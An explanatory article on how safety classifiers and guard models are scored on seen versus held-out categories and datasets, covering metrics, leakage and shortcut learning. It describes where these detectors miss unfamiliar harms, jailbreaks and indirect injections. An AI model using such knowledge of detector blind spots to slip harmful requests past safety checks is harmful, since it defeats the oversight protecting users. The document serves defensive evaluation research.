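# Seen and unseen splits in the evaluation of text safety classifiers

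## What a safety classifier does and how it is scored

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a program that labels text as harmful or benign so that a larger system, usually a chatbot or other product built on a language model, can block it or let it through. Developers train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers as a further layer for cases where that training fails. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such classifiers as "a primary layer of defense" for its own models and those of other companies.

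Researchers often report two scores for a safety classifier, one on kinds of text that were in its training data (seen) and one on kinds they deliberately kept out (unseen). The unseen score is usually lower. How much that difference means depends on what the classifier receives as input, how it assigns a label, and what the score counts.

### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier can check the user's prompt before the language model runs, or check the response afterwards. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, has a separate template for each job. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a prompt check must leave out the response, while a response check must include the prompt for context. For example, the reply "about two hours, with the lid on" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. The model outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" followed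 on the next line by the codes of the violated categories.

A category is a named kind of harm or attack, such as self-harm or copyright violation. The policy is the set of written rules that defines the harmful categories and their limits. Guard models differ in the categories they use. Meta's template lists the fourteen categories on which the company trained the previous version, Llama Guard 3, from violent crimes to the abuse of tools that run code. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has nine, including politically sensitive topics and "jailbreak", which covers attempts to override the language model's instructions. It also has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, from August 2026, starts from thirteen core categories of an older scheme, AEGIS 2.0, and adds finer ones such as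 malware and economic harm. Its developers, Singh, Doshi and colleagues, note in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) that the field has no common standard for harm categories.

Two guard models can disagree without either being wrong, because their policies differ. Meta's list of unsafe content includes specialised medical, legal and financial advice, but none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers it. A response that recommends a dose of a prescription drug could therefore be unsafe under Meta's policy and safe under Qwen3Guard's.

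### Three ways to build one

The oldest of the current designs is a small text classifier. Developers collect thousands of examples, label them under a policy and fine-tune a compact model until it reproduces the labels. OpenAI points out that the classifier is never given the policy itself and has to learn the rules from what the flagged examples have in common, so a change of policy means retraining. The classifier is fast and cheap to run. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent classifier of this type with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with guard models that have 7 to 27 billion. Unlike older classifiers, GLiGuard takes the names of the tasks and labels as part of its input. It scores all of them in a single pass over the text.

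Most of the well-known guard models are language models fine-tuned to answer a question about safety, with the policy written into the prompt. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both work this way. Users can rewrite the list of categories, although the developers trained the models on particular lists. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to take any policy. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the policy in the system message and the text to classify in the user message, and describes Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as "prebaked" by comparison. But OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so the company uses small classifiers to select the content that its slower internal model then reviews. Only testing can show whether a guard model applies a rewritten policy or falls back on the one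 from its training.

A linear probe does without the text and works from the internals of a language model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the activations of one layer over the last eight tokens of a prompt, which for Llama-3.1-8B gives 4,096 numbers, and fits a logistic regression to them. The score is

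w · x + b

where x is the list of activations after rescaling, w holds one learned weight for each number and b is a constant. That is one multiplication per number and a sum, on activations that the language model has to compute anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their best probes for cyber-attack requests came close to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Those were more elaborate than a linear probe, though. A plain linear one had a weighted test error of 6.2%, against 2.6% for the probe they selected.

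### From a score to a decision

All three designs can produce a score between 0 and 1. Llama Guard 3's score is the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its answer, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page. ShieldGemma's score comes from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether a text violates the policy. A probe applies the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to the sum above to get a score in the same range.

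The system then flags the text if its score is above a threshold, τ (or, in some systems, equal to it), and otherwise lets it through. If there are several categories, each can have its own score. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a guard model called Shieldstral scores each post on ten questions, one per harm label. The post passes if all ten scores are below 0.5, and otherwise gets the label with the highest score.

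A threshold of 0.5 is a common default, but it isn't inherently the right choice. GLiGuard uses it for its harm categories, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports it for ShieldGemma. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. A developer with other priorities would choose a different threshold for the same scores. If a language model replies only "harmful" or "harmless", its operator can't adjust the threshold without access to the token probabilities behind the answer.

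### Counting the errors

In this invented example, a classifier sorts a test set of 1,000 prompts, 100 harmful and 900 benign, as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Five of the usual metrics come straight from these cells.

| Metric | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all prompts with the correct label | 935/1,000 = 93.5% |
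| Recall | share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags | 80/100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of benign prompts that the classifier flags | 45/900 = 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged prompts that are harmful | 80/125 = 64% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 71% |

Accuracy overstates how well this classifier works. A filter that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time, because 90% of the prompts are benign.

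Recall and FPR each use a single row of the table, so they don't depend on the proportion of harmful to benign prompts (the class mix). Precision and F1 use both rows, so they change with the class mix. If the same classifier is given 500 prompts of each kind, with recall still at 80% and FPR still at 5%, it flags 400 harmful prompts and 25 benign ones. Precision rises from 64% to 94% and F1 from 71% to 86%. Some public test sets contain only harmful prompts. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these and reports only recall on them, since precision is always 100% when there are no benign prompts to flag by mistake. Recall on these sets is also a weak test, because a filter that flags everything scores 100%.

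Ranking by recall carries the same risk on a mixed test set. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compare 14 guard models on 79,331 samples and rank them by recall, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than raising a false alarm. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard comes first, with a recall of 84%. The paper's confusion matrix implies that its FPR is about 46%, which is too high for most products, although all the benign samples come from one source, where an automatic toxicity score set the labels. Qwen3Guard's position also depends heavily on its "controversial" verdicts, which the ranking counts as unsafe. If they counted as safe, its recall would fall from 84% to 47%, its precision would rise from 69% to 89%, and it would rank tenth.

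AUC, the area under the curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves from high to low, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. For example, suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.1 (these numbers are again invented). The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

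AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves the AUC at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches none of the three harmful prompts, where before it caught two. A classifier can therefore keep its AUC on an unseen kind of text and still fail in use, because its operator set the threshold using familiar text.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their labelled examples into three parts. They use the training data to set the classifier's weights, and the validation data to make the remaining choices, such as what threshold to use or which of several trained versions to keep. Neither step should use the test data, so that the final score comes from examples that did not influence the classifier.

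Choosing settings on the test data inflates the score, even when the choice is disclosed. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The Qwen Team reported an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model on seven English prompt benchmarks, using the better mode for each benchmark, as a note under the results explains. An operator has to pick a mode before the traffic arrives, and with either mode fixed throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

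Training, validation and test sets are usually made by shuffling one collection and splitting it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which builds a harmful-prompt detector on Llama-3.1-8B, divides the 261,000 harmful and benign prompts in WildJailbreak into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, with the same share of harmful prompts in each part. This makes the test in-distribution, meaning that its examples are new but come from the same sources as the training data, with the same writers or generating model, labelling rules and habits of phrasing. The Qwen Team, for instance, produced part of its training data by giving a language model a list of keywords for each category and asking it to write prompts around them. A random tenth of such data would consist of new sentences built on the same keywords.

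Developers can also make the parts of a dataset differ on purpose. Kramár and colleagues used benign prompts unrelated to coding in their validation data and only coding prompts in the corresponding test data, so that they did not tune the threshold on the same kind of text they used to test it.

Suppose a filter has a recall of 95% on an in-distribution test. Its developers can expect it to catch roughly 95% of further harmful prompts from the same sources, but they can infer very little from that figure alone about how it will handle a kind of harm that was missing from the training data. The filter might have learned something general about harmful requests, or only the vocabulary of the categories it was trained on, and it would score well on a random split either way. A better test keeps something out of training and then measures the filter on it. There are three main options for what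 to keep out.

- A category: the developers remove one kind of harm from the training data and test on it, for example by training on violence, hate and fraud and testing on self-harm.
- A dataset: they leave out one whole collection, whatever categories it contains, for example by training on WildJailbreak and testing on BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses that other people gathered and labelled.
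- A policy: they test under rules that training did not include, as Liu and colleagues do when they take guard models built around general harm categories and apply rules for financial services, such as those on misconduct and impartiality.

The word "unseen" covers all of these, though they differ greatly. A held-out dataset may consist mostly of familiar categories in new wording, while a new policy can reverse the correct label of a prompt that was in the classifier's training data. A score on unseen data is therefore hard to interpret until the paper states which of these were held out.

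## Holding out a category of harm

To hold out a category, developers remove its examples from the training data, retrain the classifier and test it on those examples. In leave-one-category-out testing, they repeat this for each category, putting the previous one back each time.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) traces the general method, which is older than guard models, to 2021 research on domain generalisation, where researchers train a model on several sources of data and test it on one they left out. In safety work, researchers can leave out a topic of harm, such as fraud, or a form of attack, such as a jailbreak. A classifier's results on an unseen topic are weak evidence of how it will handle an unseen form of attack, and vice versa.

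### The procedure

1. Fix the label scheme. The developers settle the categories and their limits before training, and give each harmful example every category that applies to it.
2. Choose a category to hold out, for example self-harm.
3. Remove every example that carries this category from the training and validation data, even if it carries others as well.
4. Retrain the classifier from the same starting point with the same settings, and choose the threshold on the remaining validation data.
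5. Test the classifier on new self-harm prompts, together with benign prompts on the same subject.
6. Restore the category and repeat from step 2 with the next one.

The seen score should come from a classifier trained on all the categories and tested on the same prompts. Suppose this classifier catches 90 of 100 self-harm prompts and the one trained without self-harm catches 75. The difficulty of the prompts can't explain the 15-point gap in recall, because both classifiers were tested on the same ones.

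Some categories are harder to classify than others even when none is held out. Training only the reduced classifier would take less compute, but a gap between its score on self-harm and its scores on the categories it was trained on could reflect this difference in difficulty. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a small classifier that also marks the words that explain its label. Islam and Surdeanu trained a version with 86 million parameters on every topic in WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts, and its F1 still ranged from 77.4 on social stereotypes to 100 on hate speech.

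Removing a category also shrinks the training set and lowers its share of harmful text, which can make the classifier less likely to flag text of any kind. To estimate this effect, the developers can do a control run in which they remove the same number of harmful examples at random from the other categories and measure how far recall on self-harm falls.

If developers hold out self-harm by deleting only the harmful prompts, the training data may still contain harmless ones on the subject, such as questions about how to support a depressed friend. The classifier then sees the subject only with the label "benign" and could learn to treat the subject itself as a sign of safety. To remove these examples too, the developers need topic labels on benign text, but many datasets label topics only for harmful text.

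### Where the held-out category leaks back

A held-out category can still influence the classifier by several routes, and most of them make the unseen score look better than it should.

Many prompts belong to more than one category. For example, a request for help in blackmailing someone with stolen photographs involves privacy, sexual content and crime. In the *Aegis2.0* (2025) dataset, annotators could assign several harm categories to an example, and the primary category is the one most annotators chose, with ties broken at random. Developers who hold out a category by deleting only the examples where it is primary would leave in those where it is secondary.

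*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a more careful way to split the data. The experiment involves pruning a language model's weights, but the same filtering works for training a classifier. To test transfer from category X to category Y, the researchers had a language model label every request with all the categories that applied, kept the requests in X but not in Y, and checked by hand that nothing from Y remained. They also removed from the test set any Y requests that belonged to X. They ran the experiment only when at least 50 examples remained after filtering, so this method can leave some pairs of categories untestable.

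This method depends on good category labels, which are often missing or unreliable. Some of the unsafe rows in the training corpus described in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) have no category, so nobody can remove them by category. Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to add harm categories to the training part of WildGuardMix, and they describe the result as weak supervision. If GPT-4.1 labels a fraud prompt as a privacy violation, the prompt stays in the training data when fraud is held out.

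Label schemes can also split one subject between two categories. WildGuardMix has a topic for causing material harm through misinformation and another for spreading false information and encouraging disinformation campaigns. Holding out only one of them leaves much of the same subject matter in the training data.

Near-duplicates are a problem even with perfect labels. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public release of jailbreak prompts in which one family repeats the same underlying request and varies mainly the text added to it. A detector could do well on that family by recognising a single request, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 distinct requests. Jaccard similarity is a simple check for duplicates. It divides the number of distinct words two prompts share by the number of distinct words across both. Islam and Surdeanu computed the highest similarity between each test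 prompt and any training prompt. Most values were low, but about 10% of the AEGIS 2.0 test prompts had a similarity of at least 0.9 to some prompt in WildGuardMix. The two datasets were published separately, so developers should expect at least as much overlap within a single dataset until they have checked.

Checking for word overlap won't reveal that training and test prompts share a template if its slots hold different words. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies instructions hidden in documents, addresses this by splitting the parts that fill its templates. It assigns 70% of the parts of each type to training and 30% to testing, and a program checks that no test part matches or contains a training part. On new combinations of the test parts, the detector had a recall of 88.0% at an FPR of 4.7%, with an AUC of 0.977. In an easier version, without a surrounding document, the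 AUC was 0.9999. The paper warns against relying on that figure, because a score so close to 1 doesn't show whether the detector generalised or found a shortcut.

If one language model wrote all the harmful prompts, they may share similar phrasing whatever their topic. The classifier can learn that phrasing from the remaining categories and then recognise it in the one held out. *Shieldstral* (2026) reduces this risk by building the test separately. Its synthetic training data uses a scheme of 73 detailed categories. The test scheme has 52, arranged in a different hierarchy, and some of them are absent from training. Different language models generated the training and test text. The classifier reached an F1 of 91.3% on this test. However, both sets were produced by having a language model rewrite safe text to fit a target category, so they may still have some similarities.

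A classifier built on a pretrained language model retains what the model learned about self-harm in pretraining, even if self-harm is deleted from the safety data. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, using only ten harmful and ten benign prompts per probe, and found high accuracy in two language models. That suggests the models already represented these subjects, although the harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets, so the probes may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. Tsatsos found that a probe for harmful requests fitted to a base model kept a similar AUC on a distilled reasoning model and a chat model derived from it, so the information the probe uses was present before any chat training.

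Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. An operator benefits from pretraining knowledge just as much as from safety data. But a good score on self-harm, a subject covered at length in the pretraining data, is weak evidence that the classifier will detect a harm that first appears after pretraining.

The last leak occurs when developers use the held-out category to pick a threshold or decide when to stop training, because the category is then no longer unseen. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) avoids this for its own detector by holding out one attack family at a time and tuning the threshold on the other families plus benign prompts. For the rival method, it reports the best of five window lengths on each held-out family, which favors the rival. In the main setting the rival tied or led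 by 0.01 to 0.02 in F1, a lead small enough that the choice of window could explain it.

Settings can matter far more than that. When Fomin had a probe read activations four tokens away from the original position, its recall on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests it had not trained on, rose from 43% to 65%. The same change lowered recall from 71% to 29% on a collection of e-mails with hidden instructions.

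### Four topics removed from WildGuardMix

Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random and trained a single version of LEG without the harmful prompts on any of the four. This version still output only "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers compared it with the full classifier on the same topics. The recall columns below are calculated from their F1 scores, using an assumption explained after the table.

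| Topic | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Implied recall, seen | Implied recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |

The paper calls the 62.2 an accuracy and describes it as reasonable for an unseen topic, but the table gives it as an F1 score. F1 makes a classifier look better when the test has no benign prompts. This test very probably has none, because only the unsafe prompts in WildGuardMix carry topics, and a test on one topic has no obvious source of benign ones. The scores also suggest this, since an F1 of 100 requires that the classifier raise no false alarms, yet the same version of LEG scores only about 87 on the whole test set.

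With no benign prompts, precision is 100%, and F1 depends on recall (R) alone:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), and therefore R = F1 / (2 − F1)

For copyright this gives 0.622 / 1.378, or about 45%. On this reading, LEG missed more than half of the copyright violations after the topic was removed from its training data, up from under a quarter. These percentages are probably based on few prompts, and the apparent improvement on violence could come from a single prompt. The smallest test set that would produce both copyright scores has 31 prompts, of which LEG catches 24 with copyright in its training data and 14 without it.

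The missing benign prompts also limit what the other three rows can show. A classifier that had started flagging more prompts of every kind would do just as well on them. That probably didn't happen here, because performance on copyright fell, but a direct test would need benign prompts about violence, fraud and disinformation.

One possible explanation for why copyright suffered and the other held-out topics did not is that nothing left in WildGuardMix looks much like copyright. LEG was still trained on the other misinformation topic, on which the full version scores 97.7, so disinformation was hardly new. Its training data also still included cyberattacks, hate speech and encouragement of unsafe actions, which have something in common with fraud and violence.

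The wording of the requests may also matter. A request for the full text of a novel uses no threatening words and closely resembles a harmless request for a summary. Benign prompts about books and songs may have stayed in the training data, labeled "safe", because they had no topic to filter by. LEG's explanations partly fit this account. Even with copyright in training, its F1 for marking the words that make a prompt unsafe was 47.7 on this topic, the lowest of all the topics tested, and it fell to 40.4 when copyright was held out. Retraining with each topic removed on its own, and then with both misinformation topics removed, would help separate these explanations.

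### Removing the neighbours too

Fomin tests more directly what related data contributes. In his main experiment he removes one dataset at a time, and in an appendix he compares this with removing a whole category of input. The categories are forms of input: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections (instructions hidden in material that the language model processes, such as e-mails) and benign text. The classifier is a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

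Plain harmful requests come from two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. When Fomin tests on AdvBench in the main experiment, HarmBench is still in the training data, and vice versa. In the appendix, Fomin removes both from the training data.

| Category held out | Accuracy, one dataset removed | Accuracy, whole category removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
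| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

AdvBench and HarmBench, the two datasets of plain requests, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. Removing the last dataset of this kind from the probe's training data lowered recall by 26.5 points. Fomin attributes the drop to how close the two datasets are in the language model's activations, where their prompts have an average similarity of 0.625, against 0.550 for comparisons with other data. Training on one dataset therefore gave the probe examples near the other. When it trained on neither, it learned about attacks mainly from jailbreaks and injections, and plain harmful requests have none of their features.

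Including a neighbouring dataset in training did not help equally in both directions. Recall on AdvBench was 91% when HarmBench was in the training data, but recall on HarmBench was only 43% when AdvBench was. The category average of 71% does not show this difference. The gap may be partly because HarmBench includes requests with supporting context.

The other two rows do not show that the probe generalises well to new forms of attack. Fomin's jailbreak category consists of two datasets, but his list of sources shows that at least two mixed collections outside the held-out categories also contain jailbreaks. These collections apparently stayed in training. If so, the probe in the row labelled "whole category removed" had still trained on thousands of prompts from collections that contain jailbreaks, and its loss of one point is unsurprising.

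Accuracy on indirect injection may have stayed level for a different reason. The category's three datasets hide instructions in e-mails, in code and tables, and in the output of software tools. They have the same purpose but look very different, so training on some of them may have helped little with the others. On one of the e-mail datasets, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets were removed from training, which Fomin attributes to the removal of confusing signals. Since overall accuracy stayed level, it must have fallen on at least one of the others.

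The small differences should also be read with caution, because the paper's figures vary between tables. With one dataset removed, the indirect-injection figure is 62.3% in this table but about 67% or 68% in others, and a change of 0.7 points is much smaller than that gap. The fall for plain harmful requests is larger than the variation in its starting point, which ranges from 67% to 71% across the paper.

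Across all datasets, removing whole categories lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and AUC by 2.8 compared with removing single datasets. These averages include the benign category, where errors are false alarms, and they barely reflect the collapse on plain requests.

### How close is the nearest training data?

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four families of such attacks in turn, from both training and validation, and kept separate benign prompts for the test. Mean recall on the unseen family was 99.98%, with no false alarms. The split is clean, but all four families have the same goal, and three of them were always in training. The result therefore shows that the detector can handle a new way of asking for the same thing.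 Because the result is so close to perfect, one would also want to rule out some simple difference between the attack prompts and the benign ones.

*BASIS* (2026) trained a probe on one type of injection attack at a time, tested it on each of six types, and compared it with a probe trained on a mixture of all six. The measure was log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Probes trained on a single type typically had a log-loss between 0.15 and 0.27 on the other types, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 76% to 86% for the correct label. The probe trained on the mixture had a log-loss of about 0.03 to 0.04, or 96% to 97%. What a probe learned from one type therefore carried over to the others, but training on all six made it much more confident in the correct label. A test that counts only correct verdicts at a fixed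 threshold could miss this difference.

Developers can measure closeness instead of guessing it from category names. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, do this for a guard model in commercial use at the security company Sangfor. They turn each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning, find the ten training examples nearest to it, and compute

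s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

where the sum runs over those ten examples x′ and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. A high s(x) means that the training data contain nothing similar. They compute the same score for each training example against the rest, and set aside any new conversation that scores above the 99th percentile of those values. Once at least 30 such conversations form a cluster, people examine it to decide whether it is a new kind of harm.

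Ming and colleagues use the score to find gaps in live traffic, but it would work equally well in a held-out test. Suppose two categories both show a gap of one point. If the prompts in one category have low scores, similar prompts stayed in the training data, so the small gap is unimpressive. If the scores are high, the classifier has handled prompts far from its training data, at least as measured by the embedding.

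The Sangfor system also provides examples of categories missing by accident. A bank noticed in its traffic that the guard model had let through requests for help with gambling, because nobody had trained it on the subject. According to Ming and colleagues, when the model meets an unfamiliar threat, it tends either to block most of the harmless text on the subject or to miss most of the harmful text.

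### Removing the category from the policy instead

Some papers that report results on "unseen categories" use a different test. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half the categories at random from the list that a guard model receives with each input, and tested whether it could identify unsafe inputs that fitted none of the remaining ones. All the categories remained in the training data. On three text benchmarks, the larger version of ProGuard, which also handles images, had an F1 of 57 to 68 on this task, against 32 to 36 for GPT-4o-mini and 17 to 32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to assign the input to a category still on the list. ProGuard had been trained on this task, with categories removed at random. Its advantage therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise when a category is missing from its instructions, which is useful to someone maintaining a policy,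 but it does not show that the model would detect a harm absent from its training data.

*RSafe* (2025) reports generalisation to "emerging" harm categories, but it bases this on WildGuardTest, a test set held out by source rather than by harm category. *SafeVision* (2025) tests on eight categories absent from its training set, including gambling and cults, but it classifies images, and each model first received a written policy and four worked examples.

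### What a small gap supports

Islam and Surdeanu conclude from their three stable topics that LEG has learned general signs of unsafe intent and does not depend on vocabulary tied to particular topics. The claim about vocabulary is plausible, since LEG still caught violent requests without having trained on that topic. But it could have done so by simpler means than understanding intent, because harmful requests on many subjects share phrases about avoiding detection, breaking the law or hurting someone, and a classifier could carry those over to a new topic.

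Another experiment in the same paper suggests that LEG does depend on individual words. The researchers hid the words that LEG had ranked as most unsafe and tested it again. Hiding three words per prompt lowered F1 from 87.1 to 77.0 on WildGuardMix, and from 86.5 to 40.4 for the version trained and tested on AEGIS 2.0. Some of this drop is appropriate, because removing the word "bomb" from a request for a bomb can make the request harmless. Still, a classifier that depends on a few words per prompt is likely to perform poorly on a new harm that people ask for in ordinary language.

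A small gap on a held-out topic therefore suggests only that the classifier will probably recognise a new topic when the requests resemble the harmful requests in its training data. LEG's test prompts came from the same collection as its training prompts, so their style was familiar. In Fomin's case, the style was unfamiliar instead. The training data still covered dangerous subjects inside jailbreaks, but it no longer included plain harmful requests, and the probe missed more than half of these in testing.

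This matters most for harms such as gambling facilitation or copyright violation, where the request may sound ordinary. A developer who finds gaps of one or two points on violence, fraud and hate speech has no good reason to expect equally small gaps on these harms. The developer would do better to collect some examples of the new harm, along with harmless requests on the same subject, and test on those.

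## Holding out a whole dataset

A held-out topic usually comes from a source that also appears in the training data, as it did in Islam and Surdeanu's test. When developers hold out a whole dataset, they also keep its authors, format, templates and labelling habits out of training.

### Learning the source instead of the harm

Suppose developers train a classifier on jailbreak prompts from one collection and office e-mails from another. All the e-mails are benign, so a greeting and a signature predict the benign label perfectly. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes text harmful. A random split won't expose this shortcut, because the e-mails in the test set have greetings and signatures too.

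Shortcuts are easiest to learn when a dataset is all harmful or all benign, because anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. Such datasets are common in the public data. Of the 17 datasets on which Fomin tests his probes, six are entirely harmful, five are entirely benign, and two more are over 90% harmful. Based on the sizes and class mixes in his table, a classifier given only the source of each prompt could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting that dataset's more common label, compared with 53% for calling everything benign.

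In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes learn such cues. They trained each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset, then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled at least 98.6% of the original prompts correctly but only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones, flagging the rest as harmful.

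In a further step, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to remove the original phrasing. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had apparently been reacting to the datasets' wording of requests. The paraphrases may also have moved the prompts closer to the style of the benign training data, but in that case the probes would still have been reacting to a cue about the prompts' source.

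### Leave-one-dataset-out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) works like leave-one-category-out testing, but holds out each dataset in turn instead of each category. Developers first merge datasets that are variants of each other. Fomin had 18 datasets and merged two in which people try to get a password out of a language model, because both use the same system prompt.

The score for dataset i is

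LODO_i = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the held-out dataset, f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is the chosen metric, such as accuracy or recall.

Fomin credits the procedure to 2021 work on domain generalisation by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and by Koh and colleagues. His contribution is to treat each dataset of prompts as a domain and to measure how much the usual tests overstate the performance of attack classifiers.

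The main drawback is that developers have to train a separate classifier for each dataset they hold out. Training a linear probe takes minutes each time, but fine-tuning a guard model with billions of parameters 17 times could be impractical.

A held-out dataset is not fully unseen if the training datasets contain copies of its text. In Fomin's benchmark, 10.5% of the prompts have an exact copy in another dataset. All of these are benign prompts shared among the all-benign datasets, so when he holds out one of those datasets, some of its prompts stay in training through the others. This slightly inflates the unseen scores on benign text. He found no harmful prompt in more than one dataset.

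### How far scores fall

Fomin's benchmark contains 105,034 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The classifier is a linear probe that reads the activations at the last token of the user's message. For the seen score, he uses five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, splits them into fifths, and tests on each fifth after training on the other four. He compares this score with the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score on four language models.

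| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this means a random benign prompt outscores a random harmful one about 4 times in 1,000 under cross-validation and 88 times in 1,000 under LODO. (The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points, so one of the printed figures is slightly off.) For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin used the test data to choose the layer, picking the one with the best LODO accuracy, so these models' LODO scores are probably a little too high.

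A bigger language model doesn't obviously help. In a partial run on Llama-3.3-70B, the LODO AUC was 0.910, about the same as for the 8-billion-parameter version. The choice of language model can still make a large difference on a single dataset. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

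Six of the datasets have an official test split, which gives a seen score for each of them. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset seen | Accuracy, dataset unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks and instruction hijacking, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | attempts to extract a password, all harmful | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
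| qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play, 60% benign | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | office e-mails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | attempts to override instructions, 63% benign | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | manipulation of context, 70% benign | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The loss on jayavibhav is larger than it looks, because half of its prompts are benign and random guessing would score 50%. The probe lost more than half of its advantage over random guessing. On safeguard it lost almost nothing. One possible reason is that other datasets in the benchmark closely resemble safeguard, and Fomin warns that LODO understates the problem when datasets were built the same way.

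The two accuracy columns use different sample pools. The seen score comes from the official test split, and the unseen score comes from the benchmark's own sample, capped at about 10,000 prompts for most datasets. For mosscap, the seen score uses 27,728 prompts and the unseen score uses 10,114. A difference in difficulty between the pools could account for part of any gap. It is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, but the 2.5-point gap on deepset amounts to about three prompts in a test split of 116.

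The loss of accuracy also occurs on test sets that contain both labels. To check whether single-label datasets caused the whole effect, Fomin recalculated the gap between cross-validation and LODO for five mixed datasets and found an average of 12.5 points of accuracy, with a range from 3.4 to 22.2. However, the training data still included all the single-label datasets, so it is unknown how large the gap would be if every source supplied both harmful and benign text.

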